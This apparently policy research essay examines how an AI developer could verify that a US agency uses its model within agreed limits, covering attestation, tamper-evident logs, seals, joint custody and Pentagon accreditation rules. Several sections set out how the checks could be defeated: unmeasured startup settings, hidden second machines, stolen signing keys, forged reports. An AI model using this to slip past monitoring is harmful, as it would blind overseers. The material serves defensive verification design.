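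Chip makers sometimes fix problems they regard as out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different weakness that requires physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The feature list for its newest server processors, the EPYC 9006 series, includes "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" but gives no detail. According to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 "Venice" to 256 Cores* (2026), the first models were already shipping in July. An agency buying a new cluster could choose these processors, but the developer would need to know which attacks the mitigations stop before relying on them.

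### What tamper-proofing would take

Baker and colleagues treat tamper evidence, meaning that a device shows when someone has interfered with it, as the minimum for verification that relies on features inside AI chips. Each chip would have to accept only approved system software and hold a signing key that its owner couldn't read or replace without leaving a trace. Unless the chips were also tamper-proof, meaning that interference wouldn't work, inspectors would have to examine a random sample of them. Baker and colleagues think manufacturers, who normally decide which system software a chip accepts, might be able to transfer that authority to a verifier.

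Current chips fall far short of this. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Stronger security also often makes chips slower, and customers care more about speed.

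One of the hardware experts interviewed for the paper said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained. This weakens the case for keeping the model's key or its use counter in such a module, because the agency would have the module in its building for years. Several other experts still thought that dedicated modules would improve AI chips, since a simple device is easier to secure than a complex one. These judgments are informed opinion, and the July 2025 working paper that reports them had not been formally peer reviewed.

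Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip after it leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the eight chips in the invented server would cost $240,000. A single agency could therefore afford to replace its chips, if someone makes one secure enough to be worth buying.

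A more recent paper, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), is slightly more hopeful. It examines whether TEEs could help enforce AI agreements and finds current ones "unacceptably vulnerable" when the inspected party is a state that possesses the servers, but argues that years of adversarial testing could fix many of the flaws. Gloria Z wrote it on a fellowship with the technical governance program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

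Gloria Z is less sure about the keys. Anyone who can certify a chip's signing key can produce valid attestations without having a chip. Outsiders also can't inspect most chip designs or the factories that make the chips. Gloria Z mentions one open design, Caliptra, which appears in AMD's feature list for the EPYC 9006. The agency and the developer could both study an open design, but they would still have to trust that the factory had followed it.

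The agency might also get around attestation without touching the hardware, by exploiting something the developer left out of the measurement. If the developer forgot to measure one startup setting, for example, an administrator could use it to turn off the log, and the chip would still correctly report the expected measurement M. Trail of Bits, a security company, emphasized the danger of these omissions when it audited WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service. Gloria Z thinks they may be the most likely way for such a system to fail.

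### Undeclared machines and other models

Even perfect attestation would cover only the machines the agency chose to show. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine, with a different model or no monitoring, next to the one the auditor checks. In a data center with 10,000 graphics chips, 1 percent of the capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty.

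One proposed countermeasure is to give a chip a quick calculation that requires the approved weights. If the weights aren't already in the chip's memory, the answer will arrive late. Repeated tests could show that the approved model is taking up the memory, leaving less room for another. The timing has to be precise, so on an air-gapped network the testing device would have to sit beside the server, in the agency's building. The tests also wouldn't cover a second server in another room.

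According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier looking for undeclared use has to account for all the work done on known clusters and rule out hidden ones. They suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from factory to destruction. But they designed their methods to find thousands of chips working for months, and they consider exempting people who own only a few. The invented agency's model can run on eight chips, which nobody would find by watching the world's chip supply.

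They also argue that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected. For the agency, that might mean leaving the developer's server alone and sending the forbidden requests to another company's model. The Pentagon already has several suppliers for its classified networks, and an agency could also download an open-weight model and run it without any developer's permission.

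The first developer's evidence would still be accurate in that case. Its log would be complete and its model would have done nothing forbidden, while the surveillance continued on another server. The developer could reasonably say its product was not involved, but anyone who wanted to know whether the agency was spying on Americans would need evidence about every model the agency uses.

Competition also makes it harder for developers to demand verification. Gloria Z expects commercial demand to fund much of the necessary work, because customers want proof that an AI company can't read their data. But a government agency has little reason to pay for proof of its own behavior, and a developer that insists on inspections can lose the contract to one that doesn't.

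### Seals, shared custody and inspections

Better physical security would not require new chips. The developer could ship the server in a tamper-evident enclosure, own and guard the server, share custody with the agency, or send inspectors. The table gives estimated costs for the invented deployment. The staffing figures are based on about 1,800 working hours per person per year, so staffing one post around the clock (8,760 hours a year) takes about five people.

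| Arrangement | What it would add | Cost to the developer | Cost to the agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Signs that someone has opened the server | The enclosure, and regular visits to check it | Repairs wait until the developer can reseal the server |
| Spot inspection | A check of the seals, settings and key records | About 48 working days a year for two people making monthly two-day visits | Outsiders enter a classified site at short notice |
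| Developer-owned machine | The developer's staff choose the software and run the key service | The hardware and about five cleared staff | It no longer administers a computer on its own network |
| Joint custody | Neither side can open the server alone | About five cleared staff for one post | Another five staff, and delays when either side is absent |

A seal works only if someone checks it in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose agency staff open the server the day after an inspection and obtain the signing key. Inspectors would find the broken seal a month later, but by then the agency may have decrypted the weights. The developer would have evidence of interference, which could be useful in court, but would have lost control of the model.

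Sampling helps less here than in Baker and colleagues' plan, which is designed to detect very large violations. If a larger agency with 50 servers broke into one of them, inspectors who examined five at random each month would have a 10 percent chance of choosing that server on each visit, and about a 47 percent chance of choosing it at least once in six months. A single key could be enough to unlock the model, so inspectors should check every seal.

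An inspector's chance of finding an undeclared server depends on surprise. With a day's warning, staff could wheel the server out of the building, though they couldn't hide a broken seal on a declared machine. Baker and colleagues note that host-country representatives accompany nuclear inspectors throughout their visits. Agency escorts would accompany the developer's inspectors in the same way, and could refuse to open certain rooms because the inspectors had no need to know about the work inside.

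Owning the machine gives the developer limited protection, because the agency still guards the building and could open the server whenever the developer's employees are away. Keeping employees there around the clock would address that problem, but it would bring a company's staff into daily contact with a secret operation, and the agency might object to that more than to the cost.

Joint custody comes closest to dealing with physical attack. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters" for analyzing the evidence that a state supplies. The verifier provides and operates the computers and protects them from tampering, while the state controls the surrounding room and can block radio signals, limit outgoing data and search people as they leave. Nuclear inspectors and their hosts try to share custody of measuring instruments in a similar way.

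The agency could put the whole server in such a room, or only the key service and the counter. The second option would interfere less with daily work and would stop administrators from secretly changing the release policy. But it would not protect the signing key in a server outside the room, so a false attestation could still cause the key service to unlock the model.

### Three kinds of customer

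The usefulness of these controls depends on who inside the agency wants to break the limit. The same server, software and contract give very different results for a careless unit, leaders who want to prove their compliance, and leaders who have decided to cheat.

| | A careless unit | Leaders who want proof | Leaders who have decided to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can interfere | One office, perhaps with one administrator | The same people, against orders | Anyone the leaders can direct |
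| Key release | Blocks an old or altered image | Shows which image the agency ran | Fails if the agency obtains a signing key |
| Tamper-evident log | Records the unit's requests | Helps answer a later accusation | Covers only the requests sent through it |
| Automated review | Alerts people who can stop the misuse | Gives an inspector cases to examine | Alerts the people responsible for the misuse |

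Suppose ten analysts start summarizing Americans' messages without their leaders' approval. They can't open the server or edit the key policy, and the staff with that access have no reason to help them. The analysts therefore have to use the approved software image, and any alert goes to a security office that wants to know about unapproved use.

An agency may want this protection for its own purposes. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026), a sales document, recommends TEEs to US agencies as a defense against malware, foreign spies and insiders, including the agency's own administrators. The developer could build its safeguards on hardware that the agency had bought to protect itself.

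Careless staff can also weaken the checks. Gloria Z warns that people tend to neglect software updates, ignore revoked keys and replace inconvenient checks with ones that verify nothing. An administrator tired of a failing certificate check might disable it for an afternoon and forget to turn it back on. Regular inspections work well for finding this kind of mistake because nobody is trying to hide it.

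Leaders have a reason to go further if they want evidence of their own compliance, perhaps because they expect questions from Congress or inherited a program they don't fully trust. They can preserve the log, send each root on time and let an inspector open entries at random. Giving up some control also helps them, because outsiders have little reason to believe evidence they know the agency could have forged. Joint custody might therefore be worth ten salaries to these leaders.

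Leaders who have decided to break the limit can use everything the agency owns. They could unlock a second copy of the model and run it elsewhere while the approved server kept answering lawful requests and producing accurate logs. Software in the approved image would not detect the second copy. They could also use another model, which would avoid the need to attack the hardware.

The mechanisms could still make cheating harder to keep secret by increasing the number of people who have to take part. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about the violation has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 percent. If the cheating also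 requires hardware specialists, a security officer and the staff who maintain the seals, twenty people might know, and the chance is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

The real chance could be much lower, because leaders would choose people they trusted. A witness would probably also have to complain to a cleared official, who might report to the same leaders.

### When a report does not arrive

A missing report would often have an innocent explanation. On the air-gapped cluster, a courier might be ill, a disk might have failed, or a security officer might want another week to study the file. The developer couldn't tell any of these from a decision to hide something, whereas on a connected system it could at least check whether the server was reachable.

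Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agency is deliberately breaking the limit. A compliant agency fails to send 5 percent of its monthly reports, and a cheating agency withholds 20 percent. After one missing report, the chance that the agency is cheating is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 31 percent.

This would justify a question but hardly an accusation. A second missing report in a row would raise the figure to 64 percent if the two failures were independent. They may not be, since one broken machine could delay both.

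By the same reasoning, six on-time reports would lower the developer's suspicion from 10 percent to about 4 percent. But if a cheating agency could forge reports, it would send them at least as reliably as an honest one, so six on-time reports would leave the suspicion at 10 percent or higher.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages: ask for clarification, investigate the particular problem, demand more intrusive checks, and finally require a temporary pause or impose partial penalties. The developer can ask for clarification on its own, but every later step needs the agency's consent, a court order, or some control over the model that the agency has already accepted. The contract could reduce the ambiguity by setting a delivery date and requiring the inspector general to explain any delay within, say, 14 days, so that the developer has a named official's explanation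 to rely on.

### Legal power over the companies

A US agency belongs to the government whose laws bind the developer and the chip makers, an advantage few other customers have. Gloria Z argues that a treaty probably shouldn't rely only on chip makers based in one of the participating countries. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, without a board seat.

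US law gives the government several ways to pressure such companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president require them to put national defense orders ahead of other work. It is less clear whether the president could use the act to make a company create a product it refuses to sell. The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier, as it did when it named Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Courts have ordered companies to hand over keys or sign software in criminal investigations. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to surrender its private encryption keys. The owner eventually gave them up and closed the service. In 2014 an appeals court upheld a contempt finding against him but did not settle whether the government was entitled to the keys. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. The phone would run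 only software that Apple had signed. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped it after getting into the phone another way.

The Apple case is close to what the developer might face. If the cluster accepted only images signed by the developer, the government might ask a court to make the developer sign one without the safeguard. Demanding that a chip maker certify a false key would be more extreme, because it would damage trust in the company's products everywhere. No public case shows the US government making such a demand. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA opposed hidden access and remote shutdown features in its chips, but this policy would not override a court order.

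An agency with physical access might never need to use these legal powers. They matter more if engineers succeed in making tamper-proof hardware, because a secret legal demand could then be the easiest way to defeat it. Requiring signatures from companies in several countries would make this harder, but a US intelligence agency would have good reason to reject a system that gave a foreign company a role in unlocking its software.

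### Whether a government should answer to its supplier

The argument for verification starts with how hard it is to oversee secret work from outside. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with repeated approval from a secret court. The public learned of the program from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it. The officials who ran the program and the judges who approved it had believed it was lawful, so their good faith was not enough to prevent unauthorized collection.

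AI may make such a program easier to hide. An agency that needs a large staff to read people's messages risks some of the staff objecting or going to an inspector. A model could summarize a million people's messages for a handful of analysts. Verification could replace some of the protection lost when fewer people have to cooperate. Gloria Z suggests that outside auditors could use attestation to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance, without seeing any user's data.

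The opposing argument is that the government, rather than its suppliers, has the right to set the limits. Voters can remove a government, Congress can change its powers and courts can stop it, whereas a company's executives answer to its owners. If each supplier enforced its own policy, the limits on US intelligence would depend on which model an agency had bought that year. Suppliers can also change their policies, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it dropped most of its own restrictions for the Pentagon. A company that could inspect secret work or stop a model would gain unelected influence over defense policy. Baker and colleagues also warn that badly designed verification can concentrate information and power.

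This objection is persuasive against giving a supplier a veto, but weaker against keeping evidence. A log that an inspector general, a congressional committee or a judge can open strengthens the institutions the objection relies on. Baker and colleagues describe a licensing scheme that provides evidence without a veto. Designated chips belonging to the inspected party approve its licences, and the verifier can watch the approvals but not block them. If only elected officials and judges read the evidence, a government that rejected even this scheme could not claim to be protecting elected officials from a company.

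## Accreditation rules for classified networks

An agency that wanted to give its supplier evidence would still need permission to install the software that produces it. Before software runs on a classified US government network, a senior official must formally accept the security risk by signing an authorization to operate. Contractors can do the testing, but only a government official can make the decision (Carroll, *Outpaced*, 2026).

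Suppose the agency in the hypothetical deployment is part of the Pentagon, and its cluster holds information classified up to secret. The developer delivers a sealed package of encrypted weights and a signed guest image. The image contains the safeguard, the automated reviewer, the log and a use counter.

### Seven steps to approval

The Pentagon's procedure is the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its Special Publication 800-37. For the sealed package it would go like this:

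1. The agency's program office finds an authorizing official whose authority covers the cluster. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, each responsible for a different kind of mission, and there is no central directory.
2. The office categorizes the cluster under Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), known as CNSSI 1253. It rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability separately, each as low, moderate or high.
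3. Those ratings produce a starting list of security requirements, called controls, from NIST Special Publication 800-53. The catalog has more than 1,000 controls, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems.
4. The developer and the agency put the controls in place and document them.
5. An assessor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks the configuration.
6. The official approves the system, refuses, or asks for more. An approval can last up to three years.
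7. The agency monitors the system and reports significant changes.

The cluster may need approval from a second official, and either official could refuse. Raw intelligence, such as the intercepted messages in the earlier example, usually counts as sensitive compartmented information. Intelligence Community Directive 503 governs systems that hold it, and the second official's authority must derive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

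Cloud services have their own scale, the Impact Levels. Level 7, above secret, appears to mean top secret, since The Indian Express describes the May 2026 agreements as covering "secret and top-secret network environments". Carroll says software designed for an approved platform can inherit more than 80 percent of its controls from that platform. A sealed package would probably inherit fewer, because the platform's logging and patching tools could not access its contents.

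The official approves people, procedures and technology together for a particular mission. If another office wants to use the same software for a different mission, it needs its own authorization. The file therefore has to describe how the agency intends to use the model. This is the closest accreditation comes to addressing the developer's third claim, that the customer uses the model only for permitted purposes. But the agency writes the description, and the developer may never see it.

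Carroll finds that authorizing officials have little to gain from approving anything unfamiliar. A breach would count against them, but a delay usually wouldn't. Some are responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. They would be asked to approve a package that is designed to keep out the agency's own administrators and comes from a supplier that wants to check how the agency behaves.

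### The Pentagon's replacement framework

The Pentagon plans to replace this procedure with the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Department of War (2025) announced in September 2025. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operate) and is supposed to replace periodic paperwork with continuous monitoring. GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense* quotes a Navy official who says the hardest part is getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

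The change was still incomplete in mid-2026. According to GovConWire's *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says* (2026), Aaron Bishop, the Pentagon's chief information security officer, said reform would roll out "over the coming months". He called the existing process "1990s mentality". In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, also described the overhaul as under way. In July the DoW CIO policy library still listed Instruction 8510.01, which applies the old framework to Pentagon systems. Carroll wrote in August that it was too early to judge the new framework.

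CNSSI 1253 may change too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued in June, gave the CNSS 90 days to review all its policies and another 90 to rescind or harmonize those it selected. That schedule runs into December 2026, so an agency that applied for accreditation in the autumn could finish the process under different rules.

Continuous monitoring would suit attestation, which produces evidence that a machine can check automatically, but it would suit a sealed package less well. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart of the process, shows the network's security team either fully onboarding a system or accepting it partially, with isolation, "re-sensoring" and an extra risk review. *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these teams must watch continuously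 for suspicious activity and triage an incident within 72 hours. They normally do this with sensors and administrator access, but NVIDIA's validated image has no administrator login. The developer would have to build a way to export security events into the image, and the team would have to accept the developer's choice of events.

### Software the agency cannot look inside

NIST's catalog requires agencies to scan systems for vulnerabilities. One of its optional controls, CM-7(8), bans executable code that comes without source code. Exceptions need a compelling mission reason and the authorizing official's approval.

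A newer Pentagon instruction adds to these demands. Davies signed it on August 31, 2026, and it took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It requires a software bill of materials, a list of every component, for commercial as well as custom software. Pentagon offices must also assess the risks of third-party components and may use only AI services with formal cybersecurity authorization (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* summarizes the requirements).

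The agency could satisfy most of this by inspecting the package before the developer seals it. A cleared laboratory could read the source code, scan the image and rebuild it to confirm that the result matches. The official would then approve one measurement, M, for attestation to check on the cluster. If someone later discovered a flaw in a common component, the agency could check the bill of materials to see whether the image contained it.

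Assessors would learn much less from inspecting the weights, because nobody can rule out hidden behavior by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. Carroll notes that assessors ask AI suppliers for some documents that are meaningless or impossible to produce for a model. Assessors would face the same problem with an unsealed model, so it isn't a good reason to reject sealing.

The instruction requires contracts to give the Pentagon enough rights to operate, maintain and modify its software over the long term, which is harder to reconcile with a sealed package. An agency with the right to modify the image could ask for a version without the safeguard. The developer would need a contract that let the agency change everything except the safeguard, and the agency's lawyers could refuse.

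### Keys, expiry and shutdown

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. It also bars suppliers from materially modifying such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

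It isn't clear whether that last phrase applies only to modification or also to disabling. If it applies only to modification, any licence that a developer can let expire violates the policy, even if the agency signed it willingly. Otherwise, an agency could knowingly accept an expiry date. An authorizing official would probably take the stricter reading, since the memorandum came three months after the government named Anthropic a supply chain risk.

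On the strict reading, the developer could not be the only party able to release the model's key or renew its licence. The compromise requiring both the developer and the agency to sign a new key policy would probably fail too, because the developer could keep the model locked after an update by refusing to sign. Renewal by any two of the developer, the agency and an inspector general appears compatible, since the agency and the inspector general could keep the model running without the developer. A counter that only reports would not conflict with this sentence.

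The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. An exception could cover a six-month licence if an agency head were willing to defend it to the White House.

The same memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. It also defines a controllable system as one whose operation somebody can monitor and correct. An agency could cite both passages to justify a tamper-evident log for its own inspector general. The developer could not enforce either passage, because the memorandum creates no rights that a company could assert in court.

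### Cryptographic modules and patches

Federal agencies generally need NIST-validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and signing. For national security systems, NSPM-12 also makes CNSS Policy 15 the standard for commercial cryptography. That policy's approved algorithms include the hash function SHA-384 but not the 32-byte version assumed in the earlier calculations. The change costs almost nothing. Each hash grows to 48 bytes, so proving that one request is in a month's log takes

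20 × 48 bytes = 960 bytes

instead of 640. The zero-knowledge proofs have a bigger problem, because Sable uses a hash function, BLAKE3, that NIST has not approved.

Validation covers a particular version of a module and can lapse, and a new version may need retesting. Shaik (2026), in *Fortanix Confidential AI for Air-Gapped Defense AI*, says Fortanix's key-management product has a certificate under the FIPS 140-2 standard. NIST had scheduled FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list in September 2026, so an agency buying equipment after that would want a certificate under the newer FIPS 140-3.

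Patches cause trouble more often. A firmware update changes the measurement, and the key service will not unlock the model until someone adds the new value to its list. Suppose AMD publishes an urgent fix and the developer takes a week to test it and sign the new value. The agency can install the fix at once and lose the model for a week, or wait and process about 245,000 requests on firmware with a known flaw. NSPM-12 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) issue emergency directives about such systems, so the agency might not be allowed to wait.

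The authorizing official may also want to review the change. Significant changes can require another review, but Carroll points out that nobody has precisely defined "significant" and that a review can take months. Bishop expects AI-assisted attacks to make patches "come fast and furious", which would make the need for multiple approvals a bigger problem.

The developer could reduce its part of the delay by agreeing in advance to accept any newer firmware that the chip maker has signed. Continuous authorization, a Pentagon procedure that an Air Force software unit, Kessel Run, began using in 2018, could reduce the official's part. The official approves the process that builds and tests updates, so each update doesn't need a separate decision. For a sealed package, that process is in the developer's offices, and the developer would have to let the government examine and monitor it. Continuous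 authorization also wouldn't speed up the first approval.

### Logs the rules already require

Tamper-evident logs fit the existing rules much better. NIST's catalog has a family of controls on audit records, including AU-9, which requires agencies to protect the records from unauthorized reading, alteration and deletion, and AU-11, which requires agencies to keep them for a set period. An enhancement, AU-9(3), calls for cryptographic protection of the records' integrity and gives signed hashes as an example. NIST's standard baselines include it only for high-impact systems, but an authorizing official can add it to any system.

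Assessors are therefore already familiar with the idea of a signed log root. The usage log differs from an ordinary audit log mainly because it contains every prompt and answer. At 4 kilobytes an entry, a month of entries would take up about 4.3 gigabytes, which is easy to store. But anyone who could read the log would see the work of every analyst in the agency, so the official might require separate keys for each office or allow only the inspector general to read it.

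The arrangement is new mainly in that someone outside the government receives the root. NIST's control catalog contains a partial precedent for this. AU-16 covers audit information that crosses organizational boundaries, and an enhancement provides for sharing it under an agreement. NIST wrote these controls for organizations that use each other's services, not for a supplier checking its customer, but the agency could still describe the arrangement under an existing heading. That matters because, by Carroll's account, a file that "looks right" gets through the process more easily.

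### Getting one number out

Suppose the package is running and the agency must send the developer two small items for March: the number of requests, 1,048,576, and one safety signal with 32 possible values. The table shows who would have to agree before the developer could read them. The times are rough estimates because the government doesn't appear to publish figures for transfers this small.

| Step | Who could refuse | First time | Later months |
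| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to send the report | Program office or agency lawyers | Weeks | A day |
| Classification review | An official with authority to classify, or a reviewer following that official's guide | Weeks to months | A day, if the format is unchanged |
| Cross-domain transfer | Security staff and the officials responsible for both networks | Days by hand, months for a new automated device | Minutes to days |
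| Release to the developer | Contracting officer or another official with release authority | Days to weeks | A day |

The classification review is the hardest step. Executive Order 13526, the basic US rule on classified information since 2009, allows the government to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that needs protection. Counts and signals reveal more as they accumulate, so the reviewer has to judge each report together with all the earlier ones.

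The developer may also hold reports from other agencies. If three agencies each send an unclassified count, the developer can compare them and notice that all three rose in the same week, which no single agency's reviewer would have seen. Either someone with authority across agencies would have to review the reports together, or the developer would have to agree to keep them separate.

Human error could delay the review or produce the wrong answer. In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications. An Air Force notice described high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-assisted classification tools within 180 days, or by early April 2027.

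The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. An alert about illegal surveillance could still be properly classified if it also revealed an intelligence method. People who are authorized to hold the information can challenge its classification, and federal regulations give the agency 60 days to answer. After 120 days without an answer, the challenger can go to an interagency panel. The developer's cleared employees could use this procedure only for a report they had already received.

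The transfer is simpler for such small messages. Cross-domain products pass approved data between networks of different classification. Under NSPM-12, the NSA tests these products and sets requirements for them through the CNSS. Such a device could easily check that a signal was one of the 32 permitted values and that a count was a whole number within an agreed range. It could not check a log root this way, because a root looks random. An employee could also read the count from one screen and type it into an unclassified computer, so that any data hidden in the file stayed behind. A 48-byte root would be 96 hexadecimal characters, which would be tedious to type but possible once a month.

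Even if a report is unclassified, the agency may mark it as controlled information and limit who can see it. If the reviewer decides that the report is secret, the agency could give it to cleared employees at a developer's site approved for secret material, but those employees could not show it to colleagues without clearances or quote it in public.

The agency could avoid most of the monthly delay by getting the format approved before it signs the contract. The classification authority would rule on the worst case, such as any six counts and six signals within the permitted ranges, and write the decision into the agency's classification guide. Later reports would need only a format check. An official could still suspend the arrangement during a sensitive operation, and a missing report might be the only sign of the suspension.

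### Vendors' claims of readiness

There appears to be no public record of an authorizing official approving confidential computing on a classified US network. Such an approval could be secret, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that none has been given.

Fortanix makes the most specific claim. Shaik says the company's software checks attestation offline and releases keys entirely inside an accreditation boundary, on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips. He names no agency that has approved it. He also says the protections work even against people with physical access to the system, but Intel's and AMD's statements about physical attacks contradict this.

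Anand Kashyap, the company's chief executive, makes a better argument in a Federal News Network commentary. Authorizing officials usually rely on documents and occasional audits, whereas attestation gives them a hardware-signed record of what was running. This record would be useful to an official worried about a rogue administrator. Kashyap calls it "continuously generated", but a server may attest only at startup. He also doesn't name an approved deployment.

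### Eighteen months or three

Nobody can reliably say how long approval of the sealed package would take. Carroll looked for government data on approval times and found no benchmarks. In one cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects, approvals took as long as 36 months, and more than half lost time getting access to the necessary websites. People also measure approval times from different starting points, some from when they sign a contract and others from when a complete file reaches the official.

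In a May 2026 Reuters article carried by The Indian Express, newer AI suppliers said the military had cut the time for bringing them onto secret and top-secret systems from 18 months or longer to less than three months. The suppliers had just won Pentagon business and had reason to sound positive, and the article gives no Pentagon data. They said the process sped up after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, but that had happened only about nine weeks earlier, so few companies could have completed the faster process from start to finish.

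Even if the figures are only roughly right, the controls can't explain most of the old delay, because the Risk Management Framework was still in force when approvals sped up. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 may have helped by requiring deadlines, appeals and written reasons for delays, although not for intelligence officials. New suppliers could also have saved time by using cloud platforms that already had approval. But the timing suggests that much of the improvement came from officials giving approvals higher priority after their leaders decided they urgently needed alternatives to Claude.

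Officials showed the same flexibility in September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a single approval process for counter-drone equipment, with the goal of approving tested systems in days or weeks. Every refusal must include a signed explanation, and requests unanswered after 30 days go to his front office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A similar order for model verification could remove many of the delays described here. Without one, an official who dislikes the sealed package can leave it in the queue while approving a competitor's unsealed model in three months.

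The Pentagon is studying some of the relevant questions. On October 27, Emil Michael asked an advisory board to examine commercial AI on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will cover a common security authorization and ways for vendors to reach customer data on those networks. The stated purpose of Michael's memo is to make commercial services easier to adopt, so the board may consider only the access vendors need to run their products. A developer that wants a monthly count or a log root could ask the board to consider those too.
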